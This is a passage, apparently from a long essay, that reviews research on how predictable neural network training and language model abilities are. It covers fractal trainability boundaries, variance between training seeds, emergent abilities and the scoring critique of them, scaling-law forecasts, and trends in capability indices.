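Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in small differences and didn't find it, either in the distance between the weights or in the barriers. Such growth is what defines chaos in the textbook sense, which the name "butterfly effect" suggests.

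### A fractal boundary

Tiny differences in learning rate can determine whether training works at all. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a two-layer network with 272 weights on 272 random examples. He gave each layer its own learning rate and tested a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 pairs of rates, about 17 million in all. For each pair, he trained for 500 steps and recorded whether the loss settled down or grew out of control. He then zoomed in on the boundary between success and failure about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

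New detail kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude in scale. Sohl-Dickstein found fractal boundaries in all six versions of the experiment, including one with only a single training example. A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1, and a shape that fills the plane has a dimension of 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the work to transformers, gives his estimates of the boundaries' dimensions as 1.17 to 1.98.

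Close to such a boundary, knowing the learning rates to several decimal places may not be enough to predict whether training will succeed, though the prediction is easy farther away. Engineers can't just avoid the boundary because, as Sohl-Dickstein points out, the best settings are typically near the edge of instability. But the boundary isn't fractal everywhere. If the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the second layer learns, and an exact formula describes its training.

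### Sensitivity is not irreducibility

Sensitivity to small changes does not imply computational irreducibility, so these results alone don't show that training is irreducible. Rule 90, for example, is sensitive to its starting row. If two starting rows differ in one cell, the difference spreads outwards forever, and the cells in which later rows differ form the same triangle that rule 90 produces from a single black cell. This triangle is also a fractal, with a dimension of about 1.58. Yet anyone can compute a distant cell of rule 90 from binomial coefficients without running the rule.

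A process can also be irreducible without being sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose a program rounds its input to the nearest whole number, writes that number in binary as a starting row, and runs rule 30 on it for a million steps. Changing the input from 7.1 to 7.2 doesn't change the result, but as far as anyone knows, finding the result still requires running all million steps.

Irreducibility, unlike sensitivity, is a problem even for people who know the starting state exactly. Someone with the exact starting weights, data and software can reproduce a run by Kwok and colleagues, but the run is irreducible if they can't get the same weights with much less work.

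Fractal boundaries are weak evidence on that question, because very simple systems have them too. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports them for gradient descent on simple loss functions with an added cosine wave, once the wave is strong enough to create extra dips.

Sensitivity does rule out one kind of shortcut, which is predicting the final weights with an approximate method. Small errors in the first steps would act like the changes Kwok and colleagues made, so the method would probably end in the wrong valley. Later errors matter less. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which a much simpler linear model approximates training after the unstable early phase. The final weights may therefore be easier to predict from a point early in training than from the starting weights.

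### Fifty language models

Language models are expensive to train repeatedly, so the best public evidence comes from small ones. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) collected ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run used about 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. The runs had different random seeds, which determined the starting weights and how documents were mixed into batches.

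Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds at each size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both among the ten largest models. Their loss spiked, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also looked at the loss. They took a finished language model, replaced part of it with random weights and trained it further. They did this 80 times with different seeds. The final training losses formed a smooth distribution with one peak, so the average of a few runs is a sensible forecast of another run's final loss. Although these were not complete training runs, the result agrees with the stable training that van der Wal and colleagues report.

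Individual answers are much less stable between runs than accuracy is. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25 percent of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agree on 62.5 percent. Two runs can therefore have the same accuracy and still give different answers to over a third of the questions.

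The two unusual runs also show that accuracy alone isn't a closed description of training, because it doesn't determine its own future. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights throughout training with statistics such as their average size and variance. In the unusual runs, these statistics began to differ from those of normal runs long before accuracy suffered. Two runs with about the same accuracy could therefore have different futures. Adding a few statistics of the weights would improve the description.

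Those statistics are harder to use as an early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict final accuracy from them only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

### Why curvature settles near a fixed value

The learning rate largely determines the sharpness of the loss at the weights, at least in plain gradient descent on the full training set. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most.

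Suppose that x is the distance from the bottom of the valley in that direction, and that the loss is λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. The slope is then λx, so a step with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weights jump across the valley but land closer to the bottom. At 250, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the jumps grow.

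In real networks, the curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the curvature then stops rising and stays near 2/η, although training might be expected to fail at that point. It also found that when the learning rate drops, the curvature climbs to the new, higher limit.

The reason is that the curvature isn't constant, and large jumps push the weights towards flatter parts of the valley. A loss with two variables is enough to show this:

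L = yx²/2 − cy

Here y is the curvature in the x direction and c is a positive constant. The term −cy lowers the loss as y grows, which stands for the tendency of curvature to rise. One step of gradient descent gives

x → (1 − ηy)x

y → y + η(c − x²/2)

While x is small, y rises. Once y passes 2/η, the jumps in x grow, and when x² exceeds 2c, y begins to fall. When y drops below 2/η, the jumps shrink and y can rise again. So if y starts close to 2/η, it oscillates around that value.

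This example assumes that curvature tends to rise and doesn't explain why it does in real networks. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously analysed another simple function and showed why its final curvature lies just below 2/η.

We can evaluate the formula without training the network, so it is a pocket of reducibility in otherwise unpredictable weights. It is useful for choosing a learning rate, but it gives no information about what the network has learned.

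### Similar representations, depending on the measure

Similar internal representations would reveal more about what networks learn. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. If they are right, how networks organise information would be partly predictable even though their weights are not.

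Two networks usually represent the same input as lists of numbers of different lengths, so researchers compare the relations between inputs. One method uses a set of images with captions. For each image, it finds the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption according to a language model, then counts the image–caption pairs that appear in both groups. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would share about 1 percent of their neighbours. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the similarities between all inputs at once.

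Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that CKA can overstate how similar large models are. When each representation is a long list of numbers and the comparison uses few inputs, even unrelated models score high. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to score high by chance.

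To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and measured how high the scores could still get. Across 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart inputs are.

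Two networks can give every input the same neighbours even though the distances between inputs differ. This would happen, for example, if every distance in one network were the square of the corresponding distance in the other.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that applying it to the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle of the models or at the end, CKA scores still changed with language-model size in the same direction as before correction. They consider it an open question whether representations converge globally.

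Counting neighbours also has a problem, because the ten nearest images are closer in a larger set, so agreeing on them requires a finer match. Shi and colleagues think this explains at least part of another team's finding that the overlap collapses on larger sets.

So far, the claim that networks converge is well supported only for neighbourhoods, at the level of detail that researchers have tested. The claim describes a trend across models and doesn't imply that repeated runs produce identical representations. Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers started from almost the same weights and still developed measurably different representations.

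### The same score from different rules

Models with similar average performance can behave very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test sentences.

They then tried sentence pairs designed to expose bad shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although both sentences contain the same words. On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. The ordinary test couldn't have revealed this variation, because a model can do well on it without relying much on word order.

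*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides these models into those that used syntax and those that mostly compared words. It also cites a finding that the two groups lie in separate valleys of the loss. Barriers like those Kwok and colleagues measured can therefore separate networks that follow different rules, even when their ordinary test scores are almost the same.

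Some differences between runs are due to luck, however, because a test has a limited number of questions and a run may happen to do well on those particular ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from real differences by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences therefore made up about 7 percent of the variance in the smaller model and 86 percent in the larger one. Luck with the questions is unlikely to explain a range as wide as the one McCoy and colleagues found, but it may fully explain a gap of half a point between two runs.

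### Abilities that only some runs learn

McCoy and colleagues' results were spread over a wide range. Zhao and colleagues found that, for some abilities, runs instead fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some runs did well on the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped suddenly because at some size the successful runs began to outnumber the failed ones.

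A similar split appeared in the language models with partly random weights, which Zhao and colleagues trained on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed near zero accuracy because they never learned the answer format. Others reached at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. All versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format.

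The smaller models still split into more than one group when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the multiple-choice questions, so the split isn't just a result of marking answers as right or wrong. The distribution of loss on the general training data had only one peak. The average loss can be this stable because a particular ability may matter for very few tokens. If a model needs an ability for one token in 100,000, and lacking it adds 5 nats to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats. By comparison, doubling Chinchilla's parameters lowers the average loss by 0.018 nats, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

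In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, most three-layer models scored around 70 percent, while most six-layer models scored 100 percent but some scored 0. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, but it was harder to predict which rule a given run would follow.

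Scores of 0 and 100 percent suggest that each run consistently applied one of two rules, and chance seems to have determined which one. If each run had found its own unrelated coincidence, the scores should have been spread across the range.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind such differences in van der Wal and colleagues' models. In one task, a model saw a sequence of numbers, followed by the beginning of the same sequence, and had to continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different times during training.

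The ability appeared abruptly, together with new patterns of attention. One part of the network began to attend to the previous token, and another to the token it needed to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from 16 such parts into the model saved just before the ability appeared, they recovered most of the improvement. They used a single example for each of their main measurements, which makes the exact timing less certain, although they report similar results with more examples. The timing varied with the seed, but people can understand the mechanism.

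### Single forecasts and distributions

The four targets of prediction vary between runs to very different degrees. Only the aggregate loss is stable enough for one number to be a useful forecast, and even then an occasional run goes wrong. The final weights vary the most, though researchers can predict some of their statistics, such as the curvature.

A forecast of a single output can at best give a probability for each possible answer, unless it uses the particular network. Some questions will get the same answer from nearly every run, and repeated runs can show which ones.

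A forecast of a particular ability also needs a distribution whenever runs fall into two groups, because the average can mislead. If 70 percent of runs always succeed at a task and 30 percent always fail, the average score is 70 percent, but every run scores either 100 or 0. A more useful forecast gives the chance that a run learns the ability and how well the runs that learn it perform.

Estimating that chance takes many runs. If an ability appeared in 74 percent of all possible runs, a set of ten runs would all have it about 5 percent of the time, so ten successes out of ten don't show that the ability always appears. Researchers can afford hundreds of runs only for small models. Developers usually train their largest model once, and even if they knew the exact chance of success, they would have to test that model to find out whether it has the ability.

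## Predicting particular abilities from scale

Wolfram doubts that the predictable aggregates of a large network reveal much about what people care about. Researchers can test this by checking whether the aggregates correctly predict particular abilities, such as solving a certain kind of mathematics problem.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, and they collected dozens of examples (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022). On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing,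 while some trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. Someone extrapolating from the small models' scores would have predicted no improvement.

The threshold for an ability can differ between models. On 14 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to chance, but a version of PaLM with only 62 billion parameters did better, even though it was trained with less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different architecture could explain the difference. A forecast based on compute alone would have missed PaLM's higher scores.

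### How strict scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

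| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.70 per token raises the score by only 3 percentage points, but going from 0.70 to 0.90 raises it by 32. On a test with 200 questions, the model in the first row would usually score zero. The score therefore seems to jump even though the model improves steadily.

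Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores on the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance with credit given only for fully correct answers. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

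They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the BIG-Bench abilities on an earlier list of emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

They also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

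### What this explanation leaves open

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as a possible cause. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores were still close to chance. But they couldn't use this improvement to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also noted that jumps occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

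A cutoff can also affect classification, because a model's choice changes only when the correct option overtakes the others. This change always looks sudden on a single question. But if it happened at a different model size for each question, the average score on a test would rise gradually. A sharp rise on the whole test requires many questions to change at about the same size, and the scoring method doesn't explain why they would.

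Other researchers raised objections in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, pointed out that the explanation doesn't predict when a score will jump, or which scores will, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. Jason Wei has argued that for arithmetic only the right answer matters. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even when the task has a single step or the score is continuous. Zhao and colleagues' small models seem to be such a case, since they split into groups with and without an ability even when measured by loss.

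Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts of measurement, but not that language models can't have emergent abilities. For the cases that are artefacts, their work suggests that forecasters can predict the accuracy per token and calculate the score from it. The prediction has to be precise, however. If a forecaster expects 0.93 per token and the model reaches 0.95, the predicted score for ten tokens is 0.48 and the actual score is 0.60.

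### From compute to loss to score

Many forecasts of abilities use two steps. The first predicts the loss from the training compute C, and the second converts the loss into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

```
loss  = α · C^(−β) + γ
score = a · σ(b · (loss − l₀)) + c        σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The first line is an ordinary scaling law. The second is an S-shaped curve in which c is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, and l₀ is the loss at which it has made half that gain. The constant b sets the steepness and is negative, because scores rise as loss falls.

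*Item Response Scaling Laws* notes that the second fit is sensitive to its starting values and settings. An invented example shows why. Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent, and the best possible score is 95 percent. Curve A has b = −10 and l₀ = 2.0, and curve B has b = −8 and l₀ = 1.9.

| Loss | Score on curve A | Score on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 25.2% | 25.3% |
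| 2.50 | 25.5% | 25.6% |
| 2.40 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 1.95 | 68.6% | 53.1% |

If the small models have losses between 2.4 and 2.6, a test of 1,000 questions can't distinguish the curves, because its sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points is far larger than the difference between them. But for a large model with a loss of 1.95, the two forecasts differ by more than 15 points, and even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't show which one is right.

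The method also assumes that the average loss contains all the information needed to predict every task, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. This is doubtful for abilities that matter for very few tokens and so hardly affect the average. Many researchers therefore use the loss on a task's own answers instead of the loss on general text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a network to forecast scores from the model's results on individual tokens.

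### Where multiple-choice tests lose information

Even the loss on the correct answer may not determine the score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step in calculating multiple-choice scores for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

The calculation of multiple-choice accuracy starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer among all the text it could produce. The second step divides this by the total probability of the available options, and the third checks whether the correct option has the highest share. For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions at the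 first step but only about 40 percent at the second. The third step lowered the correlations further.

Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options, as well as on the probability it gives the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the other three, it answers correctly, because each gets only 0.2. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. In the terms used for cellular automata, the probability of the correct answer isn't a closed description, because it leaves out detail that can change the result.

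Schaeffer and colleagues explain that these differences don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is competing with the correct answer. To predict the score, a forecaster would need to know how the probability of each wrong option on each question changes with scale. These probabilities tend to rise along with the probability of the correct answer, but they vary by several orders of magnitude around that trend.

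This qualifies the 2023 argument about scoring, which Schaeffer and Koyejo also co-wrote. In that paper, replacing accuracy with the Brier score made jumps disappear. But the Brier score of a multiple-choice answer also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, and the 2024 paper found that it did little to restore the lost correlation with compute. A score can therefore improve smoothly on average and still be hard to forecast from the probability of the correct answer.

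### Forecasts that worked

In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI describes how it forecast the model's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and says it recorded the forecast before GPT-4's training ended. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It calls the forecast for one of these groups very accurate and those for the others almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

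The selection matters because OpenAI could make forecasts only for problems that smaller models sometimes solved. The same report describes a task on which earlier models' performance had fallen as model size increased, a trend that GPT-4 reversed.

Another approach trains a "ladder" of small models to forecast the performance of a larger one. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), such a ladder takes roughly 1 percent of the compute for the target model. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) applied the two-step method to a ladder in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They predicted the accuracy of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests.

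*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a similar success with a score that combines 22 tasks. It forecasts the loss on the answers separately for 17 selected tasks, converts each loss into accuracy, and averages the results. For a large model left out of all the fits, the forecast was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. Averaging probably helps because errors on different tasks can partly cancel, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to predict a single ability.

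Researchers can also avoid training new models by using ones that others have released. Ruan and colleagues (2024) did this with about 100 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences in benchmark scores, and used these to predict how well GPT-4 would do on more complex tasks. This method takes little compute, but the models differ in much more than scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that further training after the main run can greatly change a model's scores without changing the compute used in that run. It also cites evidence that training on the kind of task being tested can make scores look more predictable.

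### How often the relation is regular

We can't infer from a few successes how often such forecasts work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores followed a simple, regular relation to loss on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

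Regular relations can also depend on seemingly minor choices. To compare models trained on different text, researchers need to measure every model's loss on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared scores on CoQA, a question-answering test, for models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on program code. On CommonsenseQA, another test, one study found a clean trend and a second found that scores rose and fell, even though both had trained models on some of the same text.

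All 46 tasks come from a single study, so the 39 percent isn't a general success rate for forecasts. The criterion was also strict, since a score that doesn't follow the simple formula may still follow an S-shaped curve. Some apparent failures come from testing too narrow a range of models. On a test called BoolQ, the models in one study showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while a wider range of models showed one. Lourie and colleagues add that better methods may overcome these difficulties, but their results show that nobody can assume a regular relation for a new task without checking.

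*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, relies on cited work with a more encouraging result. That work found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size, architecture and training settings. If this holds generally, the loss is close to a closed description as long as the data stay fixed.

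That would let developers compare two designs by their losses alone. It wouldn't tell them what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has reached yet. Lourie and colleagues say that the correspondence can hold even when nobody can predict the abilities in advance. The correspondence also can't be exact for abilities that some runs learn and others don't, because those runs can have almost the same average loss.

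### Giving small models hints

Small models often score close to zero on a hard test, so forecasters cannot extrapolate from their scores. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this by showing a model progressively more of a correct solution, which makes the test gradually easier. One method reveals the beginning of the solution, and another reveals randomly chosen words from all of it.

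Scores rise smoothly with the size of the hint. With half of the words visible, for instance, much smaller models scored above 7 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, although without hints scores stayed near zero until about 10²² operations. The central part of the fitted formula is

σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is now the logarithm of the training compute and H is the size of the hint. Only the sum matters, so a larger hint has the same effect as more compute. Small models with large hints therefore provide information about large models without hints. To make a forecast, van Adrichem and colleagues fit the formula to small models at every hint level, then enter the large model's compute and set H to zero.

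A third kind of hint worked best for long extrapolations on GSM8K. A stronger model is given the solution and influences each word the small model writes. With this method, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 percentage points. The larger model scored 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

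Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, a standard curve fitted to two models predicted a score close to 100 percent for a larger model that scored 12 percent.

These tests used models that already existed, so they are weaker evidence than advance predictions. The method also needs correct worked solutions, which are hard to get for problems that people can't yet solve. Random variation between runs also affects accuracy. The average error on GSM8K was 3.3 points over nine forecasts with several seeds at most model sizes, but 10.2 points with one seed per size.

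Still, the result counts against the idea that these abilities appear with no earlier sign in smaller models. A model that solves almost no problems on its own can need measurably less help than a weaker one, and that difference partly predicts what larger models will do.

### Watching for a known mechanism

A forecaster can use hints without knowing how the model works internally. One who knows how an ability works can instead look for its components during training, such as the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues identified. They report that larger models more often acquire the abilities that depend on these patterns, and acquire them earlier.

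Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a pattern of this kind as a warning sign. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different seeds, and tracked when each learned to continue a repeated sequence, an ability called induction. The order in which the runs acquired induction was almost perfectly predicted by when part of each network learned to attend to the previous token, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was about 15 percent of the training run.

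The warning sign isn't reliable by itself. Howe also built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and prevented the ability from developing. The sign still appeared in all ten runs. Requiring further evidence of the mechanism removed the false alarms.

This single-author preprint studies small models and covers only abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand. Such a forecast also comes during the training run, not before it. But it is a direct example of using an account of how a network works to predict what the network will be able to do, which Wolfram's no-explanation premise would lead people not to expect.

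### Trends across successive models

People without access to a developer's small models often extrapolate from the models that companies have released over the years. One measure they can use is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Its later estimate, which uses data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024.

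The trend has held up well so far. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so an increase of 15 points a year would have given a best score of about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. But this calculation was made after the fact, and nobody can tell from a single score for many benchmarks which tasks a model has newly learned to do.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days over the full series from 2019.

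A forecast depends heavily on the period chosen. In METR's table, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. A year of growth at the faster rate would raise this to about 90 hours, and a year at the slower rate to about 19 hours. Growth within either period is regular enough to fit a curve, but the data don't determine which rate will continue. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months, or about 128 days. This estimate lies between METR's two doubling times, though it uses a stricter standard of success.

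The measurements are also less certain than they look on the curves. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. It has since warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Both forecasts above exceed that limit, so METR would need longer tasks to find out which forecast was closer.

### Why these trends are weaker evidence

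In a controlled scaling experiment, researchers choose the sizes in advance, keep the data and training method as similar as possible, and report every run. If the loss falls smoothly, they have good reason to attribute the fall to scale. Models released over several years also differ in their data, architecture, compute and later training. A smooth trend across them reflects the combined effect of these differences, so researchers can't use it to tell how much any one contributed.

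Companies also choose which models to release, and they work hardest on the abilities that they or their customers value. They can train specifically for popular benchmarks. An index that follows only the best score leaves out the models that didn't improve on it. Its curve may therefore look more regular than the curve from scaling up any one kind of model.

A scaling law gives the expected loss of a model if someone trains it in the specified way, while extrapolating a trend over time also requires assuming that companies will keep finding money, chips and better methods at the same pace. The trend could end because investors lose interest, even if every scaling law remained true. A long and steady trend provides little evidence that training is reducible, because it depends as much on economics and human choices as on the computation inside networks.

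### The record of human forecasters

Experts haven't predicted abilities reliably, even though they can consider many things that a fitted curve leaves out. Researchers at OpenAI found that GPT-3, given a single example, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues recount that these researchers suspected the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 but far more compute.

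The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Randomness alone would make forecasts too high about as often as too low. Errors mostly in one direction suggest that the experts gave too little weight to the recent trend, although an unexpected acceleration could also have caused them.
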